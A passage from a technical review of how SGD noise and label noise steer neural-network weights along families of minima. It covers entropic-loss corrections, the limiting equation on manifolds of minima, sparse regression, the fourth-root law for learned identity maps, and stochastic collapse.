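Corlouer and colleagues conclude that SGD noise does not fundamentally alter the saddle-to-saddle dynamics, but their conclusion concerns the function that the network computes. Their calculation assumes balanced layers throughout, so it leaves out the drift in D that selects the factorization. The layers are also not, in general, exactly balanced at the noise equilibrium. For example, for a target of rank 3 in a four-layer network with 12 inputs and 12 outputs, isotropic label noise would make the squared norms of the outer layers four times those of the inner ones.

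They did measure the imbalance when training started from unbalanced weights. It changed little in absolute terms, but fell relative to the size of the weights, mostly because the weights grew. One would expect this without label noise, since the drift then has little time to act.

### Starting from large weights

Label noise has a more visible effect when training starts from large weights. In a very wide network with a common type of random initialization, gradient descent can fit the data while each neuron's weights hardly change. Researchers call this the lazy regime. In the rich regime, training changes the weights substantially.

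Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, proved that label noise moves a network out of the lazy regime. Their linear network has one output and far more hidden units than inputs. It could fit the original data perfectly, but the algorithm adds fresh noise to the target at every step. Write w for a neuron's incoming weights and a for its single outgoing weight. With half the squared error as the loss, a step on one example changes a² − ‖w‖² by

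η²r²((wᵀx)² − a²‖x‖²).

This is a diagonal entry of ΔD. At the start, ‖w‖² is about 1 and a² is about 1/d, so (wᵀx)² is typically about 1, while a²‖x‖² is about d_x/d. The change is therefore positive on most steps. Since a stays small, nearly all of the change comes from a decrease in ‖w‖². The outgoing weight oscillates with the label noise, and each oscillation slightly shrinks the incoming weights.

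In the second phase, the neurons' incoming weights increasingly align with the target vector, and the network converges. Simulations showed both phases. The two phases lead the network towards the equilibrium for a single output, where all the neurons' incoming weights lie along one line and the first layer has rank one.

The paper also bounds the time needed to leave the lazy regime. With high probability, every neuron has moved a distance of more than 1/√d by step

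384√(ln d)/(νη²√d),

provided that the learning rate is very small and the network wide enough. The dependence on 1/(νη²) is the same as for noise drift. However, the bound covers only the first small movement. By the drift formula, shrinking ‖w‖² by a constant factor takes about 1/(νη²) steps, and the bound is shorter than this by a factor of order √d, apart from the logarithm. A wide network can therefore leave the lazy regime long before it comes near the noise equilibrium.

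Zhang and colleagues' proof does not extend to models with several outputs, where unequal label noise can change the equilibrium. The endpoint in that case has an exact formula, but no one has proved how long SGD takes to reach it from a general starting point.

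## Noise as an extra term in the loss, and minima without a symmetry

The drift formula for C applies only to minima that a symmetry connects. A network with more weights than training examples usually has other flat directions, along which it fits the training data equally well but computes different functions. Two accounts of gradient noise cover these directions. One adds a penalty for gradient noise to the loss, which gives the entropic loss. The other follows the weights as they move along the valley of minima.

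### Correcting for one finite step

A GD step and gradient flow set off in the same direction and then separate, because the flow keeps adjusting its direction and the step doesn't. Write g for ∇L and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L. After a time η, gradient flow has reached

θ − ηg + ½η²Hg,

up to terms of order η³, whereas the GD step ends at θ − ηg. Backward error analysis, a technique from numerical mathematics, looks for a slightly different loss whose gradient flow ends where the step ends. Suppose this loss is L + ηR. The extra term moves the endpoint of the flow by −η²∇R, which cancels ½η²Hg if ∇R = ½Hg. The gradient of ‖g‖² is 2Hg, so R = ¼‖g‖² has the right gradient. GD on L therefore follows gradient flow on

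L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

with an error of order η³ per step instead of η².

In *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, Barrett and Dherin (2020) derived this loss and tested it on a network with two weights and a single training example, whose minima form a hyperbola. GD stayed closer to gradient flow on the corrected loss than to gradient flow on L, and larger learning rates led it to minima with smaller weights. The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it doesn't favour one minimum over another and only changes the path GD takes to reach one.

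### Averaging over minibatches

A minibatch step is a GD step on the minibatch loss ℓ_B, so the same correction applies with ℓ_B in place of L. The corrected loss, ℓ_B + (η/4)‖∇ℓ_B‖², penalizes the gradient norm of that one minibatch, an effect that *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) calls local. Averaging over all minibatches gives the entropic loss:

F = L + (η/4) E‖∇ℓ_B‖²

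For S independent examples, E‖∇ℓ_B‖² is ‖∇L‖² + TrΣ/S, so

F = L + (η/4)‖∇L‖² + (σ²/2)TrΣ.

At a minimum of L, only the noise term of the penalty remains. In the two-weight network with η = 0.01 and S = 1, F equals 1 + 0.01(u² + w²) on the hyperbola. F is therefore 1.0425 at (2, ½) and 1.02 at (1, 1), a small difference between two points where L is equal.

Gradient flow on F changes C at the rate −Aθ · ∇F. Here L contributes nothing, because it is constant along the family. The derivative of TrΣ along the family is −2Tr[ΣA], and in the same way the derivative of ‖∇L‖² is −2∇LᵀA∇L. This gives

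dC/dt = ½η∇LᵀA∇L + σ²Tr[ΣA],

which is the exact average drift of SGD. At a minimum only σ²Tr[ΣA] is left, so the entropic loss predicts the speed of the drift as well as its direction.

### Shuffled and independent minibatches

The agreement is not automatic. Gradient flow on each corrected minibatch loss reproduces that minibatch's step, but gradient flow on the average of these losses does not reproduce the average step. If SGD draws its minibatches independently, its average step from a given point is exactly −η∇L, the same as a GD step. The noise penalty has no effect on this average, so averaging the losses introduces an error as large as the penalty.

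Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, proved a version of the result for a different sampling scheme. They assumed that SGD uses every example exactly once per epoch, as most training code does, and they averaged the endpoint of an epoch over all orders of its m minibatches. This average endpoint lies on gradient flow on

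L + (η/4m) Σₖ ‖∇ℓₖ‖²,

where the sum runs over the minibatches, up to an error of order m³η³. The penalty arises because each step changes the gradients of the minibatches that follow it. In a shuffled epoch every minibatch affects all the later ones but never meets itself again, and the missing encounters add up to the noise term.

A small example makes the difference visible. Let a and b be two weights and let the loss be

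ℓ = ½a² + ξab,

where ξ is +1 for one training example and −1 for the other. The average loss is ½a², so every point with a = 0 is a minimum, whatever the value of b. The gradient is (a + ξb, ξa), and at a minimum its variance is b². The entropic loss therefore contains the penalty (η/4)b², which should push b towards zero.

Starting from a = 0, the first step changes a to −ηξb and leaves b unchanged. If the second step uses the other example, it changes b by −η²b, whichever example came first. This is exactly the rate that the entropic loss predicts. If the second step uses the same example again, it changes b by +η²b. Shuffled SGD always draws the other example, so b shrinks. Independent draws repeat the example half the time, so the changes to b cancel on average.

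Along a symmetric family the sampling scheme doesn't matter. The change in C is a sum of terms ½η²gᵀAg, each from a single minibatch, and no term depends on a pair of minibatches. (Shuffling a finite dataset of N examples does reduce the noise term slightly, by the factor (N − S)/(N − 1).)

Smith and colleagues tested their formula by training a wide residual network for 6,400 epochs to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10. Explicitly adding the penalty to the loss raised test accuracy at a low learning rate. The best coefficient for the penalty was 2⁻⁶, which was also the best learning rate without it. Without the penalty, the learning rate that gave the best test accuracy was 16 times the one that gave the best training accuracy, but with the penalty the two rates were equal.

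The proof requires mη to be small, and these runs were far outside that range. An epoch had about 1,560 minibatches, so at a learning rate of 2⁻⁶ the product is about 24. In the example with a and b, shuffling has much less effect in such a long epoch, because the early examples' effect on a fades before SGD reaches the late ones. The experiment supports the penalty as a description of what large learning rates do, but it doesn't test the theorem.

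Another of their experiments separates noise from step size. They replaced each SGD step with n steps of size η/n on the same minibatch. To first order in η, this leaves the noise unchanged but reduces the penalty by a factor of n. The drift in C also falls by a factor of n, because n(η/n)² = η²/n. In the limit of large n, each minibatch produces gradient flow on its own loss, which conserves C, so the drift disappears even though the minibatches are still random. The best test accuracy over a range of learning rates fell from 93.5 percent with n = 1 to 88.8 percent with n = 16, although every run had the same number of epochs.

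### A loss with fewer symmetries

Ziyin, Xu and Chuang treat SGD as moving on the landscape of the entropic loss F, and call the negative gradient of its penalty the entropic force. They prove in their main theorem that if a continuous symmetry of ℓ is also a symmetry of F for every learning rate and weight decay in some range, it must leave ‖θ‖ unchanged. F therefore loses the rescaling symmetries of ℓ but can keep rotations of the hidden units. It always keeps discrete symmetries that preserve distances, such as swapping two neurons.

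The framework also covers optimizers, such as Adam, that give each weight its own learning rate. If Λ is the matrix of learning rates, the penalty becomes the average of ¼gᵀΛg over minibatches. A rotation generally changes this penalty, so even the rotations are no longer symmetries.

Treating the noise as a penalty in the loss lets one look for a minimum instead of following the dynamics. Within a symmetric family of minima, that minimum is the noise equilibrium. Even without a symmetry, the penalty implies that a large learning rate should keep minibatch gradients small, so cutting the rate should let them grow. Ziyin, Xu and Chuang observed this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The gradients grew when the learning rate was cut at epoch 100, but a further cut at epoch 150, when the rate was already small, had little effect.

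This framework does not prove that SGD reaches a minimum of F. Arditi and colleagues base all their predictions on the entropic loss, but state that its range of validity is unknown. The entropic loss also includes only the first correction in a series. The next term, proportional to η²gᵀHg, favours flatter regions and becomes important near the edge of stability.

### How a valley turns noise into motion

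The other account starts from the shape of the loss around its minima. Take a valley with one direction across it, p, and one along its floor, q:

L = ½h(q)p²

The curvature h(q) measures how steep the valley walls are at each point q on the floor. The gradient in q is ½h′(q)p², which is zero on the floor, where p = 0. But noise keeps pushing p away from zero, and p² is positive on either side, so the average force along the floor is −½h′(q)E[p²], which points toward wider parts of the valley.

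The size of the fluctuations follows from a balance. Each step multiplies p by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²s/S, where s is the per-sample gradient variance in p. When ηh is small, the two effects balance at E[p²] = σ²s/h, and so

dq/dt = −½σ²s h′/h.

The random kicks in p have no preferred sign, but q moves steadily. It takes about 1/η² steps to cover a fixed distance, as noise drift does.

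### The limiting equation on a manifold of minima

*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) extends this reasoning to valleys with any number of directions and to any noise covariance. Its theorem assumes that the loss is smooth, that the minima form a smooth manifold (a curve, surface or higher-dimensional analogue), and that the loss curves upwards in every direction perpendicular to the manifold. The smoothness assumption excludes the kinks of ReLU networks.

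The derivation resembles the one for the drift in C. Let Φ(θ) be the minimum at which gradient flow from θ would end. Φ is constant along gradient flow, so the large term from ∇L drops out when we apply Itô's lemma to Φ, leaving only the noise terms. As η goes to zero, the position of SGD after T/η² steps converges in distribution to the solution of a stochastic differential equation on the manifold.

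The equation has four terms. Noise along the manifold produces a random walk, and a compensating term keeps this walk on the manifold where the manifold bends. Noise across the manifold produces the steady push towards wider parts of the valley. If the noise along the manifold is correlated with the noise across it, a mixed term adds to the push.

Only the push remains if every per-sample gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. This is the case when all the flat directions come from symmetries, and also when moving along the manifold leaves the network's output on every training example unchanged. Let V be the covariance of the fluctuations across the valley. The velocity in a flat direction q is then

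dq/dt = −½Tr[V ∂H/∂q], where HV + VH = 2σ²Σ.

The equation for V sets the rate at which the noise widens the fluctuations equal to the rate at which the walls narrow them. With a single direction across the valley, it gives V = σ²s/h, as before.

With isotropic noise, the random walk persists and the drift lowers the product of the nonzero eigenvalues of H. In the valley with one wall direction, isotropic noise means that s is constant, and the drift follows the slope of ln h.

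### Label noise with one output

For label noise, the equation has a simple solution. Let the network have one output f(θ, x), let the label noise ε have variance ν, and suppose that the network has learned everything predictable about the target. The per-sample gradient of (y − f)² is −2ε∇f, so

Σ = 4ν E[∇f ∇fᵀ].

The Hessian of (y − f)² is 2∇f∇fᵀ − 2ε∇²f. The part with ε averages to zero, which leaves H = 2E[∇f∇fᵀ]. The noise covariance is therefore proportional to the Hessian:

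Σ = 2νH

SGD is noisiest in the directions where the walls are steepest, and the two effects cancel. The equation for V gives fluctuations of the same variance, 2σ²ν, in every direction across the valley. Substituting this into the velocity gives

dq/dt = −σ²ν ∂(Tr H)/∂q.

The weights move along the minima in the direction that reduces the sharpness, Tr H. In the two-weight network, Tr H is 2(u² + w²). On the hyperbola, this is smallest at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). With several outputs, the proportionality between Σ and H requires isotropic label noise.

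### From a local result to a global one

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, discovered this effect of label noise. They considered networks that can fit every training example exactly and added fresh random noise to the label at each step. This is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains each example twice, once with its label slightly too high and once slightly too low, so no network can fit both copies. They showed that a solution with zero training error attracts SGD only if, among such solutions, it locally minimizes the mean of ‖∇f‖², which is proportional to Tr H.

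In one of their experiments, the task is to recover a hidden 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 linear measurements. The model represents the matrix as UUᵀ, with U starting at the identity. SGD quickly fitted the measurements with or without label noise. Label noise also brought the error on new measurements down to zero, over a time proportional to 1/η², whereas that error stayed large without it. In this model the mean of ‖∇f‖² is proportional to ‖U‖², which equals the sum of the eigenvalues of UUᵀ. Minimizing that sum favours low-rank matrices.

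Blanc and colleagues' proof covers only about η^(−1.6) steps of SGD, during which the weights move a distance of order η^0.4. This distance goes to zero as η does, so the result shows which way the weights start to move but not where they end up.

Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, combined many such local stretches into a global result. Within a polynomial number of steps, label-noise SGD comes close to a stationary point of L plus a sharpness penalty. The theorem doesn't guarantee that SGD stays there.

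Their penalty also holds for large learning rates. In a direction with curvature h, the exact variance of the fluctuations is larger than the small-step value by a factor of 2/(2 − ηh). Integrating the resulting force gives

−(ν/S) Σᵢ ln(1 − ηhᵢ/2),

where the hᵢ are the eigenvalues of H. For small η this is σ²ν Tr H. At ηh = 1 the penalty on a direction is 39 percent larger than the small-step formula gives, and at ηh = 1.8 it is 2.6 times as large. Large learning rates therefore put extra pressure on the steepest directions, an effect that the first-order entropic loss misses.

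Damian and colleagues tested the prediction on ResNet-18 classifiers that already fitted all of CIFAR-10's training images but generalized poorly, with test accuracies of 76 and 48 percent. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at these points, so the researchers randomly flipped labels with probability 0.2 during training. The network that started at 76 percent reached the accuracy of a normal SGD run, and the other came within 1 percent of it. Test accuracy rose as the estimated sharpness fell.

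### Sparse regression

The clearest benefit of noise-driven selection so far is in sparse regression. The task is to find d coefficients, only κ of which are nonzero, from fewer than d training examples. The model writes each coefficient as

βⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ²,

which makes it a diagonal linear network. Some of its flat directions come from symmetries, since uⱼ and vⱼ can change together while βⱼ stays fixed. Others change the coefficients themselves, in combinations that don't affect any training example. Along these directions the network computes different functions, so the noise selects what the network predicts on new data and not only how it represents its predictions.

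For inputs of ±1, Tr H is proportional to the sum of uⱼ² + vⱼ² over all j. For a given βⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when one of the two weights is zero, where it equals |βⱼ|. Minimizing the sharpness therefore amounts to minimizing the sum of the |βⱼ|, the ℓ₁ norm of β. Statisticians have long minimized this norm to recover sparse coefficients from few examples.

HaoChen and colleagues (2021) proved that label-noise SGD recovers the coefficients from about κ² examples, up to logarithmic factors. According to Li, Wang and Arora, that proof needed coefficients of 0 or 1 and a three-phase learning-rate schedule. Li, Wang and Arora reduced the number of examples to order κ ln d, which is the best possible up to a constant. Their result allows any sparse coefficients, a sufficiently small constant learning rate and almost any starting point.

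GD from large initial weights needs on the order of d examples. In this lazy regime, with n examples and Gaussian inputs, its expected error is at least 1 − n/d times the error from predicting zero everywhere. With d = 10,000 and κ = 100, κ ln d is about 920 and κ² is 10,000, though the true requirements include unknown constant factors. With 920 examples, GD from large weights would remove on average at most about 9 percent of the error from predicting zero. GD from small weights also favours sparse solutions, so the noise's advantage is that it removes the dependence on the starting point.

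The one-step formula explains how. With half the squared error as the loss, let r be the prediction error on an example and zⱼ its jth input. An SGD step on that example multiplies uⱼ by 1 − 2ηrzⱼ and vⱼ by 1 + 2ηrzⱼ, so

new uⱼvⱼ = (1 − 4η²r²zⱼ²) · old uⱼvⱼ.

Gradient flow conserves the product uⱼvⱼ, and a large value keeps the network in the lazy regime. Each noisy step shrinks the product, and after many steps it has been multiplied by about exp(−4η² Σ r²zⱼ²), where the sum runs over the steps taken. With label noise, this sum grows for as long as training continues, so the product goes to zero.

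Without label noise, the sum stops growing once the network fits its data. The product then keeps some of its initial value, and slow training shrinks it more than fast training because the errors stay large for longer. Pesme and colleagues (2021) studied diagonal networks with a continuous model of SGD and likewise related the strength of the bias to the speed of training.

### Where the two accounts agree and differ

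Along a symmetric family, the entropic loss and the limiting equation give the same drift for any noise covariance. Moving along the family changes the Hessian from H to e^{−λA}He^{−λA}, whose derivative at λ = 0 is −(AH + HA). Putting this into the velocity formula gives

dC/dt = ½Tr[A(HV + VH)] = σ²Tr[ΣA].

The two accounts also agree for label noise with one output, where both the penalty (σ²/2)TrΣ and the limiting equation lead to lower Tr H.

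The entropic force and the limiting equation can differ in other directions, because the force depends on how the amount of noise changes along the manifold, while the equation depends on how the curvature changes. In the loss ½a² + ξab, the curvature across the valley is 1 for every b, so the limiting equation predicts no motion, which is correct for the independent minibatches it assumes. The entropic loss predicts that b shrinks, which is correct for short shuffled epochs.

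The entropic loss and the limiting equation can also disagree about rotations of the hidden units in a product of matrices. The entropic loss is the same for every rotation, so it exerts no force. In the limiting equation, the velocity along a rotation with antisymmetric generator A is −½Tr[A(HV − VH)]. This is zero when Σ and H commute, meaning they have the same principal directions, but generally not otherwise. When it is nonzero, the weights keep moving even at a point where the noise balances for every symmetric generator, so that point is not a true equilibrium.

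An unexplained result of Arditi and colleagues is consistent with this account. When the inputs and the label noise had different principal directions, the factorization that SGD learned differed from the minimum of the entropic loss, and the gap remained at smaller learning rates. In such a network, Σ and H don't commute at the predicted minimum, so under the limiting equation the parameters move steadily away from it.

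For some kinds of noise, no penalty can describe where SGD goes. Damian and colleagues showed that, with a general noise covariance, the function that SGD locally decreases can change as the weights move. They also constructed an example in which minibatch SGD cycles forever.

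## Learning the identity map: label noise and parametrization decide the factorization

The identity map, whose output equals its input, is the simplest target for a product of matrices. Arditi and colleagues used it to test how SGD divides a function between layers. In one dimension, their problem reduces to the two-weight network, where SGD settles at two equal weights. In higher dimensions, if some outputs have noisier labels than others, SGD learns layers that stretch some directions and compress others, although together they leave the input unchanged.

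### A task that zero weights already solve

The network has two residual layers, each of which adds a learned correction to its own input:

f(x) = (I + W₂)(I + W₁)x

The target is y = x + ε. The inputs are Gaussian with covariance I, and the label noise is independent across the d outputs, with a different variance νᵢ in each and an average variance of one. Setting W₁ and W₂ to zero gives the best possible predictor. This case motivated residual networks, which were expected to push their corrections to zero more easily than a network could build the identity from scratch.

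The effective layers are M₁ = I + W₁ and M₂ = I + W₂. The loss is minimal whenever M₂M₁ = I, so M₁ can be any invertible matrix as long as M₂ is its inverse. In 16 dimensions these solutions form a 256-dimensional set, and the zero-weight solution is one point in it.

### The fourth-root law

At every one of these solutions the prediction error is ε, and the per-sample gradients are

−2(M₂ᵀε)xᵀ in W₁ and −2ε(M₁x)ᵀ in W₂.

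Both gradients depend on how M₁ stretches its input, which the Gram matrix G = M₁ᵀM₁ records. Averaging their squared norms and substituting M₂ = M₁⁻¹ gives the noise penalty in the entropic loss:

(ηd/S)[Tr G + Tr(Σ_ε G⁻¹)]

The first term comes from noise in the second layer and the second from noise in the first. The derivative of the bracket with respect to G is I − G⁻¹Σ_εG⁻¹, which is zero when G² = Σ_ε. Since the penalty is strictly convex in G, its only minimum is

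G = Σ_ε^½.

The singular values of M₁ are the square roots of the eigenvalues of G, so they are νᵢ^¼, the fourth roots of the noise variances. The singular values of M₂ are νᵢ^(−¼). The general solution for deep linear networks gives the same result when the target matrix is I.

The fourth root is easiest to understand one direction at a time. Suppose M₁ multiplies direction i by a and M₂ divides it by a. The second layer receives activations of size a, so its gradient variance is proportional to a². The first layer receives errors that M₂ has divided by a, so its gradient variance is proportional to νᵢ/a². The two variances are equal when a⁴ = νᵢ.

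With two outputs whose noise variances are 1.8 and 0.2, G has eigenvalues 1.342 and 0.447. The first layer scales the noisier direction by 1.158 and the cleaner one by 0.669, and the second layer scales them by 0.863 and 1.495. The bracket in the penalty is 3.58, compared with 4 for identity layers. SGD therefore moves away from the zero-weight solution, which reduces gradient noise by about 11 percent.

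The layers become very unequal if one output has almost no label noise. A variance of 0.0001 gives singular values of 0.1 and 10. With zero variance, there is no finite equilibrium, because the noise keeps falling as the first layer shrinks and the second grows. In two-dimensional tests with variances down to 0.0001, the singular values settled near their predicted values, and halving the learning rate brought them closer.

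### Weight decay and the zero-weight solution

Weight decay applies to the corrections W₁ and W₂, so it pulls M₁ and M₂ towards the identity rather than towards zero. For a direction that M₁ multiplies by a, the penalties add up to

(ηd/S)(a² + νa⁻²) + γ[(a − 1)² + (a⁻¹ − 1)²].

Setting the derivative to zero gives a quartic equation with one positive root. For the example above, with η = 0.005 and batches of one, the roots are:

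| Weight decay γ | a at noise variance 0.2 | a at noise variance 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.669 | 1.158 |
| 0.01 | 0.828 | 1.113 |
| 0.1 | 0.965 | 1.032 |

Neither value reaches one, however strong the weight decay. At a = 1 the weight-decay penalty is flat, but the noise penalty has a slope of 2(ηd/S)(1 − ν), so a small move away from one always lowers the total. For large γ the distance from one is about (ηd/S)|ν − 1|/(2γ). If all the outputs are equally noisy, zero weights minimize both penalties.

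### How closely SGD follows the prediction

The main tests used 16 dimensions and a fresh minibatch at every step, so the networks could not memorize label noise. With unequal noise variances, the learned singular values closely matched the fourth-root law, and with weight decay they matched the roots of the quartic.

To check how training settings affect the result, Arditi and colleagues ran every combination of three learning rates (0.0025, 0.005 and 0.01) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32) ten times. The largest noise variance was 100 times the smallest, which puts the predicted singular values between 0.45 and 1.44. In all nine settings, the Gram matrix approached its predicted value and then fluctuated around it. After averaging over the last quarter of training, its relative error was between 0.005 and 0.048, compared with 0.585 for identity layers. Smaller learning rates and larger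 batches reduced the fluctuations.

These results don't prove convergence, and they cover only a constant learning rate without momentum.

### Three layers

As in the general solution for deep linear networks, only the first and last layers treat the directions differently. With three layers, the middle one multiplies them all by the same constant,

c = (Tr Σ_ε^½ / d)^⅓.

The singular values are c^(−½)νᵢ^¼ in the first layer, c in the middle layer and c^(−½)νᵢ^(−¼) in the last. In the two-output example, the three layers multiply the noisy direction by 1.18, 0.96 and 0.88 in turn, and the cleaner one by 0.68, 0.96 and 1.52.

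The learned layers followed this pattern in 16 dimensions. Four- and five-layer networks trained in eight dimensions also had unequal singular values only in their first and last layers.

### Writing each correction as a product

The result changes if each correction is a product of two trainable matrices, W = AB. The network can still compute the same functions, but the gradients differ. If g is the gradient with respect to W, the chain rule gives gBᵀ for A and Aᵀg for B. When both factors are zero, both gradients are zero on every example, even with noisy labels.

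Zero weights therefore have no gradient noise. Arditi and colleagues prove that no other solution of the identity task has this property if the inputs and the label noise vary in every direction. The noise penalty thus selects the zero-weight solution without weight decay, whether or not the outputs are equally noisy.

In one dimension, a single residual layer computes (1 + ab)x. Training fits abx to y − x, which is ε, so a and b form a two-weight network with a pure-noise target. The noise drift in such a network shrinks both weights to zero.

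With two layers, the corrections can also be nonzero and cancel. Let p be the first effective weight, so the second is 1/p. If the two factors of each correction have equal magnitude and p is positive, the total gradient variance is

8|p − 1|(p + 1/p²),

whereas for direct weights it is 4(p² + 1/p²). At p = 1 the factored network has no noise, while the direct network has a variance of 8. Near p = 1, the noise in the factored network is proportional to the absolute size of the correction. The same dependence produced the preference for a small ℓ₁ norm in sparse regression.

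For a direct comparison, the researchers started factored and unfactored networks from the same nonzero corrections, which cancelled each other. They also tested networks with ReLU activations, using blocks of the form h + A·ReLU(Bh) and h + W·ReLU(h). After 800,000 steps, they measured the typical size of each block's correction relative to the input and added the two:

| Form of the correction | Activation | Size, equal noise | Size, unequal noise |
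|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Linear | 0.915 | 1.203 |
| Direct | ReLU | 0.868 | 0.805 |
| Factored | Linear | 0.0016 | 0.0016 |
| Factored | ReLU | 0.0028 | 0.0030 |

All the networks learned the identity with relative errors below 1 percent. In the direct networks, the two blocks still made large corrections that nearly cancelled, while in the factored networks the corrections almost disappeared. The theory covers only the linear networks, so the effect in the ReLU networks is observed but not proved.

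### Stochastic collapse

The zero-weight point of the factored network is an example of an invariant set, which *Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) defines as a region of weight space that SGD can never leave once it has entered. For most common activations, one such set contains all weight settings where a given neuron has zero incoming and outgoing weights and zero bias. Another contains the settings where two neurons in a layer have identical weights, because every gradient step then changes both neurons in the same way.

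Gradient noise can attract SGD towards these sets. In one dimension, with the invariant set at zero, let D be the gradient variance multiplied by σ². The set attracts the weight if

L″(0) + ½D″(0) > 0.

The noise term comes from repeated random multiplication, as in the collapse of a linear network at high noise. Since D″(0) is never negative, the noise can pull the weight to zero even if the loss has a maximum there.

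When a neuron has something to learn, the noise must exceed a threshold to collapse it, and the collapse raises the training loss. The corrections in the factored identity network have nothing to learn. Near zero, the product of two small weights changes the loss only at fourth order, so there is no curvature for the noise to overcome. Any amount of label noise therefore collapses the corrections without raising the training loss.

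Chen and colleagues also looked for collapse in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with GELU, a smooth activation without the rescaling symmetry. Many layers of the trained networks contained large groups of neurons with almost identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates generally left fewer independent neurons. The effect of batch size was more complicated, and the ratio of learning rate to batch size alone does not explain it.

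Collapse may help a network ignore weak patterns that come from noise in its training data. In a model of a two-layer linear network, the researchers found that SGD never learns a singular value of the target below a threshold proportional to the learning rate. In the image classifiers, a longer initial phase at a high learning rate led to fewer independent neurons and better test accuracy after the rate was cut. This agrees with the model, although a longer initial phase could improve accuracy in other ways.

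### Choosing a parametrization to get a desired bias

SGD is biased toward zero in the factored network because all the network's gradients vanish there. A parametrization whose gradients vanish at other values could bias SGD toward those values instead. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) gives a recipe for choosing such a parametrization.

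They represent each learned number w by two trainable numbers u and v, combined into the complex number ζ = u + iv, and choose a holomorphic function P(ζ), one with a complex derivative. The real and imaginary parts of such a function have perpendicular gradients everywhere, so if the imaginary part determines w, gradient flow conserves the real part. Choosing P = ζ²/2 gives w = uv and the conserved quantity ½(u² − v²), as in the two-weight network. The gradient of w vanishes wherever P′ is zero, so they can place the zeros of P′ at the desired values.

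To favour −1 and +1, the recipe gives P = ζ³ + 3ζ and

w = ½v(3 + 3u² − v²).

The gradient of w is zero only at (u, v) = (0, 1) and (0, −1), where w is 1 and −1. An SGD step multiplies u by 1 − 3ηvg, where g is the derivative of the minibatch loss with respect to w. If the logarithm of this factor's absolute value is negative on average, u shrinks to zero. The step in v is then proportional to 1 − v², so v stops changing at 1 or −1.

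The test was to recover 1,770 unknown couplings, each −1 or +1, between 60 magnetic spins from 1,062 energy measurements. These were too few for ordinary regression to determine the couplings, and its average error was about 0.5 per coupling. The new parametrization recovered all of them almost exactly, as did regression with an explicit penalty for values other than ±1. Aladrah and colleagues added random noise to the energies during training, because without it the drift would fade as the model fitted the data.

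The experiment shows that a parametrization can replace an explicit penalty when one knows the possible values in advance. The evidence is narrow because all ten runs used the same couplings and measurements and the researchers chose the training settings by comparing the results with the true couplings. Their analysis gives conditions under which u goes to zero, but it assumes that w converges to one of the targets.

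### What the starting point still decides

In the direct network, noise determines G but not the rotation of the hidden units. In 16 dimensions, G fixes 136 of the 256 degrees of freedom in M₁ and leaves the other 120 free.

With equal noise in every output, G is the identity, so M₁ can be any orthogonal matrix. As expected, the learned eigenvalues lay near the unit circle in the complex plane, but their positions depended on the initialization. Small random initial corrections led to eigenvalues on an arc near +1, and larger corrections spread them around more of the circle. Weight decay here penalizes distance from the identity, so it can select among these orthogonal matrices.

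The sign of the determinant of M₁ also depends on the starting point. Solutions with positive and negative determinants form two separate pieces, like the two branches of the hyperbola. Crossing between them would make M₁ singular and its inverse M₂ infinite. The initial sign doesn't always decide which piece SGD reaches, because the determinant can change sign before the network first learns the identity.

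With weight decay and equal noise, networks with a positive determinant moved towards the identity. Networks with a negative determinant can't reach it, and weight decay favours the closest orthogonal matrix they can reach, a reflection with one eigenvalue at −1 and the rest at +1.

The starting point also limits the factored network. In one dimension, the lowest gradient variance on the negative branch is 32, which occurs when both effective weights are −1 and both corrections are −2. The factored networks in the experiment began with corrections small enough to guarantee a positive determinant, so their collapse doesn't show that zero can be reached from every start.

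### When the input and noise covariances do not commute

The fourth-root law assumes inputs with equal variance in every direction. For other inputs, the minimum of the noise penalty satisfies

GΣ_xG = (Tr Σ_x / Tr Σ_ε) Σ_ε.

This prediction works when Σ_x and Σ_ε commute, that is, when they share the same principal directions. Arditi and colleagues tested in two dimensions what happens when they don't. They used the same ratio of variances (3, 5 or 10) for the inputs and the label noise, and varied the angle between the two sets of principal directions. The covariances commute at angles of 0 and 90 degrees but not at 45.

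At 45 degrees, the learned G was further from the prediction than in the commuting cases. The discrepancy grew with the ratio of the variances and remained when the learning rate was lowered from 0.02 to 0.005. The number of steps was raised to keep the total drift the same, so shorter effective training doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers did not identify the cause.

One possible cause is motion along rotations of the hidden units, though this is an inference from the theory that Arditi and colleagues did not establish. The balance conditions of Ziyin and colleagues don't cover rotations, which have no conserved quantity, so the hidden units could keep rotating even when the noise balances.

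Such motion can affect G because the conserved quantities describe the hidden units, while G describes the inputs. At any solution, the conserved matrix M₂ᵀM₂ − M₁M₁ᵀ determines P = M₁M₁ᵀ. But P leaves an orthogonal matrix R undetermined in

M₁ = P^½R, which gives G = RᵀPR.

If R turns while P stays fixed, the principal directions of G also turn, unless all its eigenvalues are equal. This turning unbalances the noise, so the drift starts to change P.

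The limiting equation for motion along the minima predicts such a turn unless the gradient noise covariance commutes with the Hessian. At the predicted G, these two matrices commute exactly when Σ_x and Σ_ε do. For covariances close to the identity, the turning speed is proportional to σ²(Σ_εΣ_x − Σ_xΣ_ε), so it is zero in the experiments where Σ_x and Σ_ε commute and grows as the variances become more unequal.

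This would also explain why a smaller learning rate doesn't close the gap to the predicted G. R turns and the noise drift restores balance at speeds that are both proportional to σ², and lowering the learning rate slows both equally.

The entropic loss doesn't capture this effect because it models the motion as descent on a fixed penalty. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) describes the drift of SGD as a "semi-gradient". The drift lowers a noise-weighted measure of curvature as if the noise weights were constant, although they change as the network's parameters change.

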